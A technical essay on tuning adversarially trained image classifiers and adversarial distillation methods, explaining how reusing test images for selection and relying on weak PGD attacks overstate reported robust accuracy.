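# Tuning adversarially trained models on robust accuracy, and how the choice of evaluation attack distorts the result

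## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and the settings to be tuned

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change its answer. The method has many settings, or hyperparameters, that must be fixed before training starts. Researchers usually choose them by training many models, attacking each one, and keeping the model that still gives the most correct answers. They then publish that model's score under attack. This score tends to be too high for two reasons. The same images may be used both to choose the model and to score it, and the attack may miss harmful changes that a better attack would find.

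An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Networks with ordinary training have almost no protection against such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A one-step attack cut that accuracy to 6.4%.

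### The threat model and the two main training methods

The threat model defines which alterations count as slight. It is the set S of changes δ that the attacker may make to an image x. For small colour images, S commonly allows each pixel value to change by at most ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The attacker also knows the network completely. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of examples that a classifier gets right under every change in S. Papers report robust accuracy under a stated attack, which is higher than this true robust accuracy.

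Standard adversarial training, or PGD-AT, follows directly from the threat model. Mądry and colleagues look for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label, L is the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) and E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

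Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives an approximate answer to the inner problem. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the update as

proposal = δ + α · sign(gradient)
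new δ = max(min(proposal, ε), −ε)

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2, in units of 1/255, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. If a pixel value started at 120, the attack has already raised it by 7, and the gradient there is +0.03, the next step would bring the shift to +9. The limit is 8, so the value becomes 128. A second value started at 200 and now has a shift of −3, with a gradient of +0.0004. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the shift still changes by 2, to −1, and the value becomes 199. A third started at 254 and has a shift of +1, with a positive gradient. A shift of +3 would give 257, which is above the maximum brightness, so the value stays at 255. PGD-7 takes seven such steps from a random starting point, so it can move a value by up to 14 levels within a range 16 levels wide.

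Adversarial training runs the attack on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights with a gradient step on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, and rely instead on their observation that the loss on attacked images falls steadily in practice.

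TRADES, the main alternative, makes the price of robustness an explicit setting. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups: images that the classifier gets wrong with no attack at all, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

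L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean image x, and x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of that image. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term, which does not use the label, penalises the network when its output on x′ differs from its output on x. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the weight of that penalty.

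On CIFAR-10, with a small network (ResNet-18) and a 20-step PGD attack, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Going from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by one more point and lowered clean accuracy by two. A search that ranked these models by robust accuracy alone would pick β = 5, the largest value tried, which led β = 4 by 0.39 points, with a stated spread of ±0.33. Adversarial distillation, in which a small student model learns to copy a robust teacher, adds more weights of this kind.

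### What else there is to tune

Adversarial training also requires choosing all the settings of ordinary training: the learning rate (the size of each weight update), the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights towards zero), the batch size and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared 21 published implementations on CIFAR-10. Peak learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256, weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and training length from 30 to 300 epochs. They found that a slightly different weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, which is more than many new methods gain.

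The settings also interact. With a larger network, Pang and colleagues found that increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate lowered robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back up to 55.49%. Someone who tuned batch size first and learning rate afterwards could easily settle on the wrong values. Many people now avoid this problem by copying published settings. *Bag of Tricks* used a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 128 and 110 epochs, and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same values.

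The stopping epoch and the strength of the attack used in training matter more in adversarial training than elsewhere. Rice and colleagues trained a PGD-AT model on CIFAR-10 whose error under a 10-step attack rose from 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut to 51.4% at the end of training. Because of this effect, which they named robust overfitting, the search should include the choice of checkpoint (the saved weights from one point in training). The strength of the training attack depends chiefly on its number of steps. More steps produce harder training examples but slow down training, since each step needs another pass through the network.

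A full search over all this takes a lot of compute. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) covered nine settings on three pairs of network and dataset, along with several training lengths, PGD step counts and attack bounds, for a total of 19,208 configurations and about 50,000 GPU hours. The models had a phase of ordinary training before the adversarial phase. Letting the two phases use different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes raised the number of configurations from 320 to 2,560. Compared with the best configuration with shared settings, the best of these reduced error under attack by about 5% on average, in relative terms, and by much more in some cases.

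A table of good values is unlikely to replace the search. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) concluded that no settings work well everywhere. The best value can also depend on the attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that a lower learning rate helps against attacks carried over from another model, while a higher one helps against attacks that query the model itself.

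### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack that finds an adversarial example for an image shows that the classifier is not robust there, but a failed attack does not show that it is robust, because the attack may have missed a harmful change. The share of images classified correctly under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the share that would be classified correctly under every permitted change. Computing this second share exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Certification methods instead prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true share.

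The bound can drop by about 10 percentage points when the same network is tested with a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Running PGD for more steps does not fix all its weaknesses. PGD maximizes a loss as a proxy for changing the predicted label, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a three-class example in which the point of highest loss is still classified correctly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two further faults. A fixed step size is a poor choice, and results depend heavily on its value. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss also vanishes when the network gives the correct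 class a probability close to 1. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. PGD then has no gradient to follow, which is one form of gradient masking.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points during 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
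- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this loss divides the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The targeted form aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, where the first two look for the highest loss within the limit.
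- Square Attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a random search that alters square patches of the image and reads only the network's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The robust accuracies below are percentages reported by Croce and Hein for four CIFAR-10 models with public weights.

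| Model | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, β = 6 (Zhang and colleagues) | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

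On the two ordinary adversarially trained models, targeted APGD-DLR accounts for nearly all of the drop in robust accuracy, and the other three attacks together lower it by less than a further quarter of a point. The other three matter for unusual models. Cross-entropy PGD alone would have given the third model a robust accuracy of almost 80%, about twice its AutoAttack figure, and on the fourth model only the gradient-free attack came close to the AutoAttack figure. Across the models without random components, targeted APGD-DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the other three were 59 to 89 points behind in their worst cases.

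The AutoAttack ensemble still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The fourth model's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random restarts. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless describes AutoAttack as the usual test for classifiers without random components. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues test their own randomised model with a separate version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over repeated runs.

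### The tuning loop and the two parts of its error

A sound search uses three separate sets of examples: training data to fit the weights, validation data to rank configurations and checkpoints, and test data to compute the published score, only after a single model has been chosen. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no validation set, so one must be held out from the training images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000. Many papers skip this step and rank on the test images.

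The tuning loop is the same whichever images it uses to rank the configurations. It takes a list of configurations, training data, n selection examples and a selection attack.

1. Train a model with the next configuration, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Run the selection attack on the selection examples against each checkpoint, and record the share that the model still gets right.
3. Keep the checkpoint if its share is the highest so far.
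4. Return to step 1 until the list is empty, then report the model in hand and its score.

Twenty configurations with 110 checkpoints each make 2,200 scores, and the loop reports the largest.

Let S be the winner's score on the selection examples, A₁ the accuracy to expect from it on new examples under the same attack, and A₀ its true robust accuracy. Then the overstatement is

S − A₀ = (S − A₁) + (A₁ − A₀)

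The first bracket is the selection bias. Every score is an expected value plus an error that depends on which images are in the set, and picking the highest score favours models whose error is positive. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one score falls from 1.6 points with 1,000 examples to 0.5 points with 10,000. If the selection images played no part in training, the average bias from picking the best of K candidates is at most √(ln K / 2n), where n is the number of examples. For 20 candidates, this bound is 3.9 points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 with 10,000. The bias should be well below the bound when the candidates make mostly the same mistakes, as neighbouring checkpoints do.

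The second bracket is the attack gap, the share of images that the winner classifies correctly under the selection attack although an adversarial example exists. Testing on more images does not reduce it. If the attack misses an existing adversarial example on 5% of images, the score is 5 points too high whether the test set has 1,000 images or 100,000. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined the same quantity in terms of loss and called it obscurity. They pointed out that in ordinary testing the average loss on fresh examples is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas under attack the estimate is biased however many examples are used. The gap can be very large. The PixelDefend defence scored 75% on CIFAR-10 under the attack first used against it and below 10% under theirs.

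The exact attack gap is unknown because it depends on the true robust accuracy, but a stronger attack gives an approximate lower bound. The gap varies between configurations. The default PGD-AT model of Pang and colleagues scored 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack, a difference of 5.1 points. A variant that began training with a weakened attack and strengthened it at epochs 40 and 100 scored 53.22% and 46.04%, a difference of 7.2 points. Its clean accuracy was four points higher. Someone who looked only at PGD-10 and clean accuracy would probably choose the variant and lose about 2.5 points under AutoAttack without noticing.

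A larger selection set can make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose one model has a true robust accuracy of 49% and an attack gap of 4 points, and another has 46% and a gap of 8. Their expected scores are 53% and 54%. With 200 selection images, the better model often scores higher by chance, but with a million the worse model almost always does.

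## How distillation weights and teachers have been chosen

Small networks gain less from adversarial training than large ones do. Adversarial distillation tries to close that gap by training a small student to match a robust teacher's class probabilities. This adds the weights and temperature in the student's loss, and the choice of teacher, to the settings that can be tuned. Researchers swept the loss weights for all the early methods under a 20-step PGD attack, but for years few people tuned the choice of teacher.

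### Four losses in one notation

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) proposed ARD, the first of the four methods below. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) proposed introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), and *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposed robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD). The fourth method, adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), dates from 2023, and its loss is written here as in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025).

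Let S(x) and T(x) be the class probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to a clean image x, and let x′ be the attacked version of x. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class y has a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. A subscript τ means the network divides its class scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities.

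| Method | The student minimises | The training attack maximises |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | CE(S(x′), y) | CE(S(x′), y) |
| TRADES | CE(S(x), y) + β·KL(S(x′), S(x)) | KL(S(x′), S(x)) |
| ARD | (1−α)·CE(S_τ(x), y) + α·τ²·KL(S_τ(x′), T_τ(x)) | CE(S(x′), y) |
| IAD (version I) | (1−α)·CE(S(x), y) + α·τ²·[KL(S_τ(x′), T_τ(x)) + γ·KL(S_τ(x′), S_τ(x))] | CE(S(x′), y) |
| RSLAD | (1−α)·KL(S(x), T(x)) + α·KL(S(x′), T(x)) | KL(S(x′), T(x)) |
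| AdaAD | KL(S(x′), T(x′)) | KL(S(x′), T(x′)) |

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. The table puts the student first, as the ARD, IAD and RSLAD papers do, but Lee and Chung put the teacher first for the same methods. Anyone who reimplements one of these losses should check the released code.

Zi and colleagues point out that TRADES is already self-distillation, because the network's own output on the clean image serves as the target. ARD uses a separate teacher's output as the target instead. RSLAD also replaces the label with the teacher's output, and its training attack searches for the image on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's. (The main equation in the RSLAD paper has x where the attack needs x′, which would leave nothing to maximise, but the paper's side-by-side comparison of losses gives the form described here.) Unlike the others,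 AdaAD also runs the teacher on the attacked image.

The weight α means something slightly different in each method. In ARD it sets the weight on matching the teacher under attack relative to classifying clean images correctly, and α = 1 removes the label from the loss. In RSLAD both terms match the teacher, and α divides the weight between clean and attacked images. The ratio α/(1−α) then corresponds to β in TRADES, so α = 5/6 is the counterpart of β = 5.

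IAD adds a TRADES-like term with its own weight γ. Zhu and colleagues observed that the teacher misclassifies more of the student's attacked images as training goes on, and they wanted the student to rely on its own clean output in those cases. They set γ = 1 − w, where w is the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image, raised to a power b (β in their paper). If that probability is 0.3, b = 0.1 gives γ = 0.11 and b = 1 gives γ = 0.7. The term stays off during a warm-up period because an untrained student's output is not worth copying.

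The temperature τ controls how much the student learns about the wrong classes. Suppose a teacher scores three classes 6, 3 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, and at τ = 30 they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Dividing the scores by τ also shrinks the gradient, and the factor τ² compensates for that. Zi and colleagues found that RSLAD did not need a temperature, so they fixed τ at 1.

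The choice of loss also limits how large a sweep is practical. AdaAD's training attack needs gradients through the teacher at every step. On one GPU, Lee and Chung measured 1.23 training epochs an hour for AdaAD and 10.93 for RSLAD. At 200 epochs per student, a sweep of eight weights would take about 54 days with AdaAD and six with RSLAD.

### What the ARD and IAD sweeps found

Goldblum and colleagues swept α and τ on CIFAR-10 for a MobileNetV2 student with a TRADES-trained WideResNet teacher, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. Lowering α from 1 to 0.95 raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70% and cut robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28%. At α = 0.7 the figures were 90.57% and 25.18%. At α = 0.5 both were lower, at 83.00% and 13.09%, which breaks the pattern so sharply that a failed run or a misprint seems likely.

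As with β in TRADES, ranking by robust accuracy alone selects the end of the range, here α = 1, which drops the label term. Goldblum and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 but 0.93 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. They also found that reducing the number of attack steps in training trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy much as lowering α does, and takes less time. With 4 steps instead of 10, at α = 1, they got 84.28% clean and 46.49% robust accuracy, almost the same as with α = 0.95. A search over both settings would therefore use much of its compute on models with nearly the same accuracies.

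Temperature had little effect on ARD's robust accuracy. Values of 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 gave 49.57%, 48.77%, 48.93%, 50.42% and 48.97%, with no trend. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that ARD is not sensitive to temperature, but for CIFAR-10 they used τ = 30, which had the highest score. This probably inflates ARD's advantage slightly. ARD beat a PGD-AT student of the same architecture, which scored 46.90%, by 3.5 points at τ = 30 and by 1.9 points at the worst temperature.

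Zhu and colleagues evaluated some of their weight sweeps under several attacks, and the measured effect of the weights depended on the attack. With a ResNet-18 student, raising b from 0.01 to 1 increased PGD-20 accuracy at every step, from 51.49% to 52.64%. AutoAttack accuracy over the same steps was 48.26%, 48.73%, 48.53%, 48.43% and 48.61%. They describe robustness as rising with b under all their stronger attacks, but the AutoAttack figures for this version of IAD are flat. Someone tuning with PGD-20 would choose b = 1 and lose about two points of clean accuracy without a clear gain in AutoAttack accuracy.

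The same effect is larger for the weight γ. Replacing the adaptive γ with a constant value of 4 raised PGD-20 accuracy from 52.14% to 55.78%, an apparent gain of 3.6 points. Under the CW attack, which works on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one, accuracy rose by only about half a point, from 50.74% to 51.29%. Clean accuracy fell by almost five points.

Their temperature sweep is the most worrying of the three. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raised ARD's PGD-20 accuracy from 51.36% to 55.81% and IAD's from 52.14% to 55.71%, with clean accuracy practically unchanged. Such a gain would be remarkable if it were real, but Zhu and colleagues give no result under a stronger attack for τ = 0.1. They ran their main experiments at τ = 1, whereas an automatic search using PGD-20 accuracy would have chosen 0.1.

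### The RSLAD weight: a maximum on a plateau

Zi and colleagues swept the weight α with a ResNet-18 student and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. The teacher was trained with TRADES and scores 53.08% under AutoAttack. They measured every student on the CIFAR-10 test set with the 20-step PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES, and they picked the best checkpoint of each run with the same attack. They therefore used one attack to choose both the epoch and the weight, and they compared weights on the same test images that they used for the published scores.

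Robust accuracy rose quickly as the weight on the adversarial term increased to match the weight on the clean term. At adversarial-to-clean ratios above 1:1, it fluctuated slightly around 55.9% and was highest at 5:1. Zi and colleagues do not state which α they used for their main results, where the RSLAD student scores 55.94%.

The sweep is good evidence that the adversarial term should weigh at least as much as the clean one, and fairly good evidence that the exact ratio matters little above 1:1, at least for this student and teacher. It does not show that 5:1 is best, because one of several equally good settings will still score highest by chance, and a repeat with new random seeds would probably favor another. Lee and Chung trained RSLAD students with three seeds each, though with a different teacher, and found a standard deviation of 0.33 points under PGD-20. If five equally good settings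 varied by that much independently, the best of them would score about 0.4 points above their common average.

Picking the wrong point on the plateau therefore lowers robust accuracy very little under this attack, and the winning value's score is only slightly too high. But a plateau under one attack can be a slope under another, as IAD's γ shows in reverse, and Zi and colleagues plotted the sweep under only one attack. They also left clean accuracy out of the plot. When several values have nearly the same robust accuracy, the obvious way to choose between them is by clean accuracy or a stronger attack.

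The attack was also mild. When Zi and colleagues ran a second 20-step PGD attack with the settings of Mądry and colleagues, the same student's robust accuracy fell to 54.24%, and under AutoAttack it was 51.49%.

RSLAD nevertheless kept its lead under AutoAttack, which was not used in the sweep. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the best rival was 1.74 points behind under the selection attack and 2.26 points behind under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 4.45 points lower under AutoAttack than under the selection attack for both the RSLAD and TRADES students, so nothing suggests that the sweep had found a weight that raises accuracy only against PGD. On CIFAR-100, the lead shrank under AutoAttack, from 1.32 to 1.05 points with ResNet-18 and from 0.63 to 0.38 with MobileNetV2, so Zi and colleagues' statement that the improvements are more pronounced under AutoAttack holds for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

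Checkpoint selection did not create the lead either. At the last epoch, the ResNet-18 student still scored 51.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.27% for the best rival. However, AutoAttack ran on the same test images that were used for choosing, so it cannot remove any bias from those choices. The rivals also had shorter training runs.

### SAAD: a rule with clean accuracy in it

Lee and Chung's sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), from December 2025, gives each training image a weight that grows with the teacher's uncertainty on the attacked version, measured as entropy. It applies this weight to an AdaAD-style loss with an extra term from a method called IGDM. A variant, SAAD-C, adds a term that trains the student to copy the teacher on clean images, mostly those where the teacher is confident under attack. Lee and Chung chose this term's coefficient by a different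 rule, using a small grid search to maximise clean accuracy while keeping AutoAttack accuracy comparable to that of SAAD without the term.

These are their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student.

| Clean weight | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.69 | 50.35 |
| 0.05 | 84.72 | 50.19 |
| 0.1 | 85.49 | 50.14 |
| 0.15 | 85.91 | 49.90 |
| 0.2 | 86.39 | 49.72 |
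| 0.25 | 87.93 | 47.02 |
| 0.3 | 88.13 | 42.65 |
| 0.5 | 88.19 | 40.78 |

Lee and Chung chose 0.2, which raises clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.63 points. The next value up raises clean accuracy by another 1.5 points but lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7. Their rule improves on the earlier sweeps because it ranks values using a strong attack and includes a way to choose between them when robust accuracy is nearly flat. Its weakness is that they give no number for "comparable". A tolerance of half a point would have selected 0.15, and a quarter of a point would have selected 0.1.

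Robust accuracy also drops sharply near the chosen value. Lee and Chung used a weight of 0.2 for both of their students and both of their teachers on CIFAR-10, and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.5 would have lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by almost ten points, so the value does not carry over from one dataset to another.

Lee and Chung don't mention a validation split, and their row for 0.2 matches the test scores in their main results under every attack. Their search therefore seems to have used the test images, as RSLAD's did.

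They also expected a clean term to be worth tuning again because, they write, earlier methods, including RSLAD, had one but set its weight to zero in practice. This seems to conflict with the RSLAD sweep, where the best ratio, 5:1, gives the clean term a sixth of the total weight. Anyone comparing against "RSLAD" should check which version was run.

### The teacher as a setting

The choice of teacher can matter more than any of these weights. Goldblum and colleagues had already found that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. They first tried plain distillation, in which the student sees only clean images. A ResNet-18 teacher with 44.46% accuracy under PGD-20 produced a MobileNetV2 student with 38.21%, while a WideResNet teacher with 56.61% produced one with 21.69%. Distilling on attacked images, as ARD does, raised the second student's accuracy to 50.42% and seemed to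 have solved the problem.

Zi and colleagues tried six teachers of increasing size with RSLAD and a ResNet-18 student. The student's AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 50.6% and 50.8% with the three smallest teachers, reached 51.49% with WideResNet-34-10, and fell to 50.27% with the largest, even though that teacher was the most robust. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to the teacher becoming too complex for the student. The differences are small, and the two largest teachers came from another group with a different training recipe, so size was not the only thing that changed. The gap between teachers also depended on the attack. WideResNet-34-10 beat the next size up by 0.09 points under the PGD attack they used for selection and by a full point under AutoAttack.

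The effect is much larger with stronger teachers. Lee and Chung took 15 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six methods. The table lists their RSLAD results for four of the teachers, identified by RobustBench name. "Overfitting" is the fall in the student's PGD-20 test accuracy from its best epoch to its last.

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) | Overfitting (points) | Transferable images (%) |
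|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen2021LTD, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 98.1 |
| Rebuffi2021Fixing, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 67.7 |
| Bartoldson2024Adversarial, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 19.9 |
| Gowal2021Improving, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 14.9 |

The teacher with 73.71% robust accuracy produced a student eight points worse than the teacher with 56.94% did. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46%. Five of the 15 teachers produced students that averaged below that across the six methods. These averages ranged from 41.81% to 51.87% across teachers, whereas with the best teacher the six methods differed by at most three points.

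Part of this comes from the choice of checkpoint. The student scores appear to come from the last epoch, although Lee and Chung do not say so. If they do, keeping the best checkpoint would recover perhaps five of the eight points between the first and third teachers, judging by the overfitting column. In Lee and Chung's three-seed comparison, averaging the student's weights over the later epochs also raised RSLAD from 40.57% to 46.60% with the last teacher in the table. Comparing teachers at the last epoch mostly measures how badly each student overfits.

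SAAD, which includes such averaging, reached 50.34% with the 73.71% teacher. That is a large improvement, but still below the 52.21% that plain RSLAD got from the weaker teacher. When the teacher can be changed, it looks better to try that first.

### Why robust teachers fail

Teacher capacity alone does not explain these results. Four of the 15 teachers are the same size (all WideResNet-28-10), but their students' averages ranged from 41.81% to 48.50%. A teacher with the student's own architecture, ResNet-18, did worse than TRADES.

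Lee and Chung argue in the 2025 paper that a student learns little from a teacher that is unaffected by attacks crafted against the student. They call a training image transferable if such an attack moves the teacher's output closer to its output under its own worst-case attack than to its output on the clean image. When the attack does not transfer, the teacher remains almost certain of the correct class, so its soft label is nearly a hard label and the student loses the protection against overfitting that soft labels give. The share of transferable images, in the last column above, tracks the student's robustness far better than the teacher's own score does.

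They tested directly whether more confident labels lead to overfitting. They mixed increasing proportions of the true label into the outputs of Rebuffi2021Fixing, a teacher that works well. As the proportion grew, the students' predictions under attack varied more between training subsets, and greater variation coincided with more overfitting. This is better evidence than the correlation across teachers, because only the confidence of the labels changed. A practical drawback of using the measure to choose a teacher is that it requires training a student first, because it depends on the student's attacks.

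Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, look for the cause of poor transfer in particular training images. They trained ResNet-18 in six ways, two without a teacher and four with different teachers, using ten random seeds for each. All 60 models, taken at their most robust epoch, failed under attack on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can often robustly learn images that a small network cannot, so these images are not simply mislabelled or corrupt.

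A large teacher may therefore be confident on such an image because of valid features that the student cannot represent. The student can match that confidence only by memorising noise in the image, which an attacker can then exploit on new images. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified model, a two-layer network that cannot represent one of two robust features. With a confident teacher, the gradient on the unlearnable images is almost the same as with hard labels, and the student overfits just as in ordinary adversarial training. With a teacher that is uncertain on those images, the student's fit to the noise stays at its initial level for longer than memorising the noise would otherwise take. The proof assumes that the student cannot represent the feature and that the training attack can change only the part of the image that carries the signal, so it shows that the mechanism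 is possible but not how much of the effect it explains in real networks.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust test accuracy fell for a PGD-AT model and for the student of a confident teacher, but stayed steady for the student of an uncertain teacher.

From this they derive a way to choose a teacher in advance:

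1. Train one PGD-AT model and stop at its most robust epoch.
2. List the training images that it gets wrong under attack.
3. Attack those images with PGD-10 and compute each candidate teacher's average entropy on them.
4. Prefer the teacher with the highest entropy.

Across a wide set of public models, this entropy correlated strongly with the student's final robust accuracy, while the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy correlated negatively with the student's. Lee and Chung also tested five distillation methods with one teacher from each end of the entropy scale. With the low-entropy teacher (0.059), students averaged 40.68% under AutoAttack, and their PGD-20 accuracy fell 7.23 points between the best and last epochs. With the high-entropy teacher (1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes), students averaged 50.59%, and their PGD-20 accuracy fell 0.53 points.

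The procedure appeals to tuners mainly because it needs only training images and one reference model, so they can choose a teacher without using the test set or training a student for every candidate. It makes sense only for comparing teachers that are already robust, since a network that gives every class equal probability has the highest entropy. Because the scores come from the final epoch, the criterion may mostly predict overfitting. It is less clear whether it ranks teachers as well when each student's best checkpoint is used.

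### How a 2026 method reports its choice

These problems are known, but reporting is not yet routine. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CGARD, a method that looks for two altered versions of each image, one that misleads the student and one on which the teacher is at least as sure of the correct class as on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's output on both, and a weight α divides the loss between them.

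Li and colleagues set α to 0.7. They do not say how they chose it, which images or attack they used to do so, or whether they kept the best or the last checkpoint. They report AutoAttack results for every student, and they reran all the rival methods themselves. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CGARD scored 52.46% and AdaAD, the best rival, scored 52.02%.

That lead of 0.44 points depends on the weight α. With only one of the two loss terms (α = 0 or α = 1), CGARD scored 51.84% and 51.83%, slightly below AdaAD. It is ahead only at an intermediate α, and 0.7 is the only such value with a published score. The paper does not explain how 0.7 was chosen. If it came from a sweep on the test images, selection bias could account for some or all of a lead this size. The result is more convincing if 0.7 was a first guess or was chosen on held-out images. This is only one paper, so it cannot show how the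 whole field chooses weights.

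## Choosing settings and checkpoints without the test set

Selection bias could explain a lead as small as CGARD's 0.44 points if the bias is usually that large. A short calculation gives an estimate, which can be checked against several experiments on reused test sets.

### The size of selection bias

If a model's accuracy on new examples under the selection attack is p, the standard error of its score on n images is √(p(1−p)/n). At 50% accuracy with 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points.

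Suppose 20 configurations are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal. The largest of 20 such errors is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the top-scoring configuration looks about 0.93 points better than it is.

The errors are not really independent, because all the configurations face the same images. If the test set happens to contain many easy images, every score goes up. Let ρ be the correlation between two models' scores. A share ρ of each score's variance is then common to all the models and has no influence on which of them wins. Only the remainder matters, so

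selection bias ≈ m(K) · √(1−ρ) · √(p(1−p)/n)

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal values. With ρ = 0.8, the bias for 20 configurations falls from 0.93 to 0.42 points. The table gives the bias in points for equally good candidates at 50% accuracy.

| Candidates | 10,000 images, ρ = 0 | 10,000 images, ρ = 0.8 | 1,000 images, ρ = 0 | 1,000 images, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
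| 5 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 1.84 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 2.95 | 1.32 |
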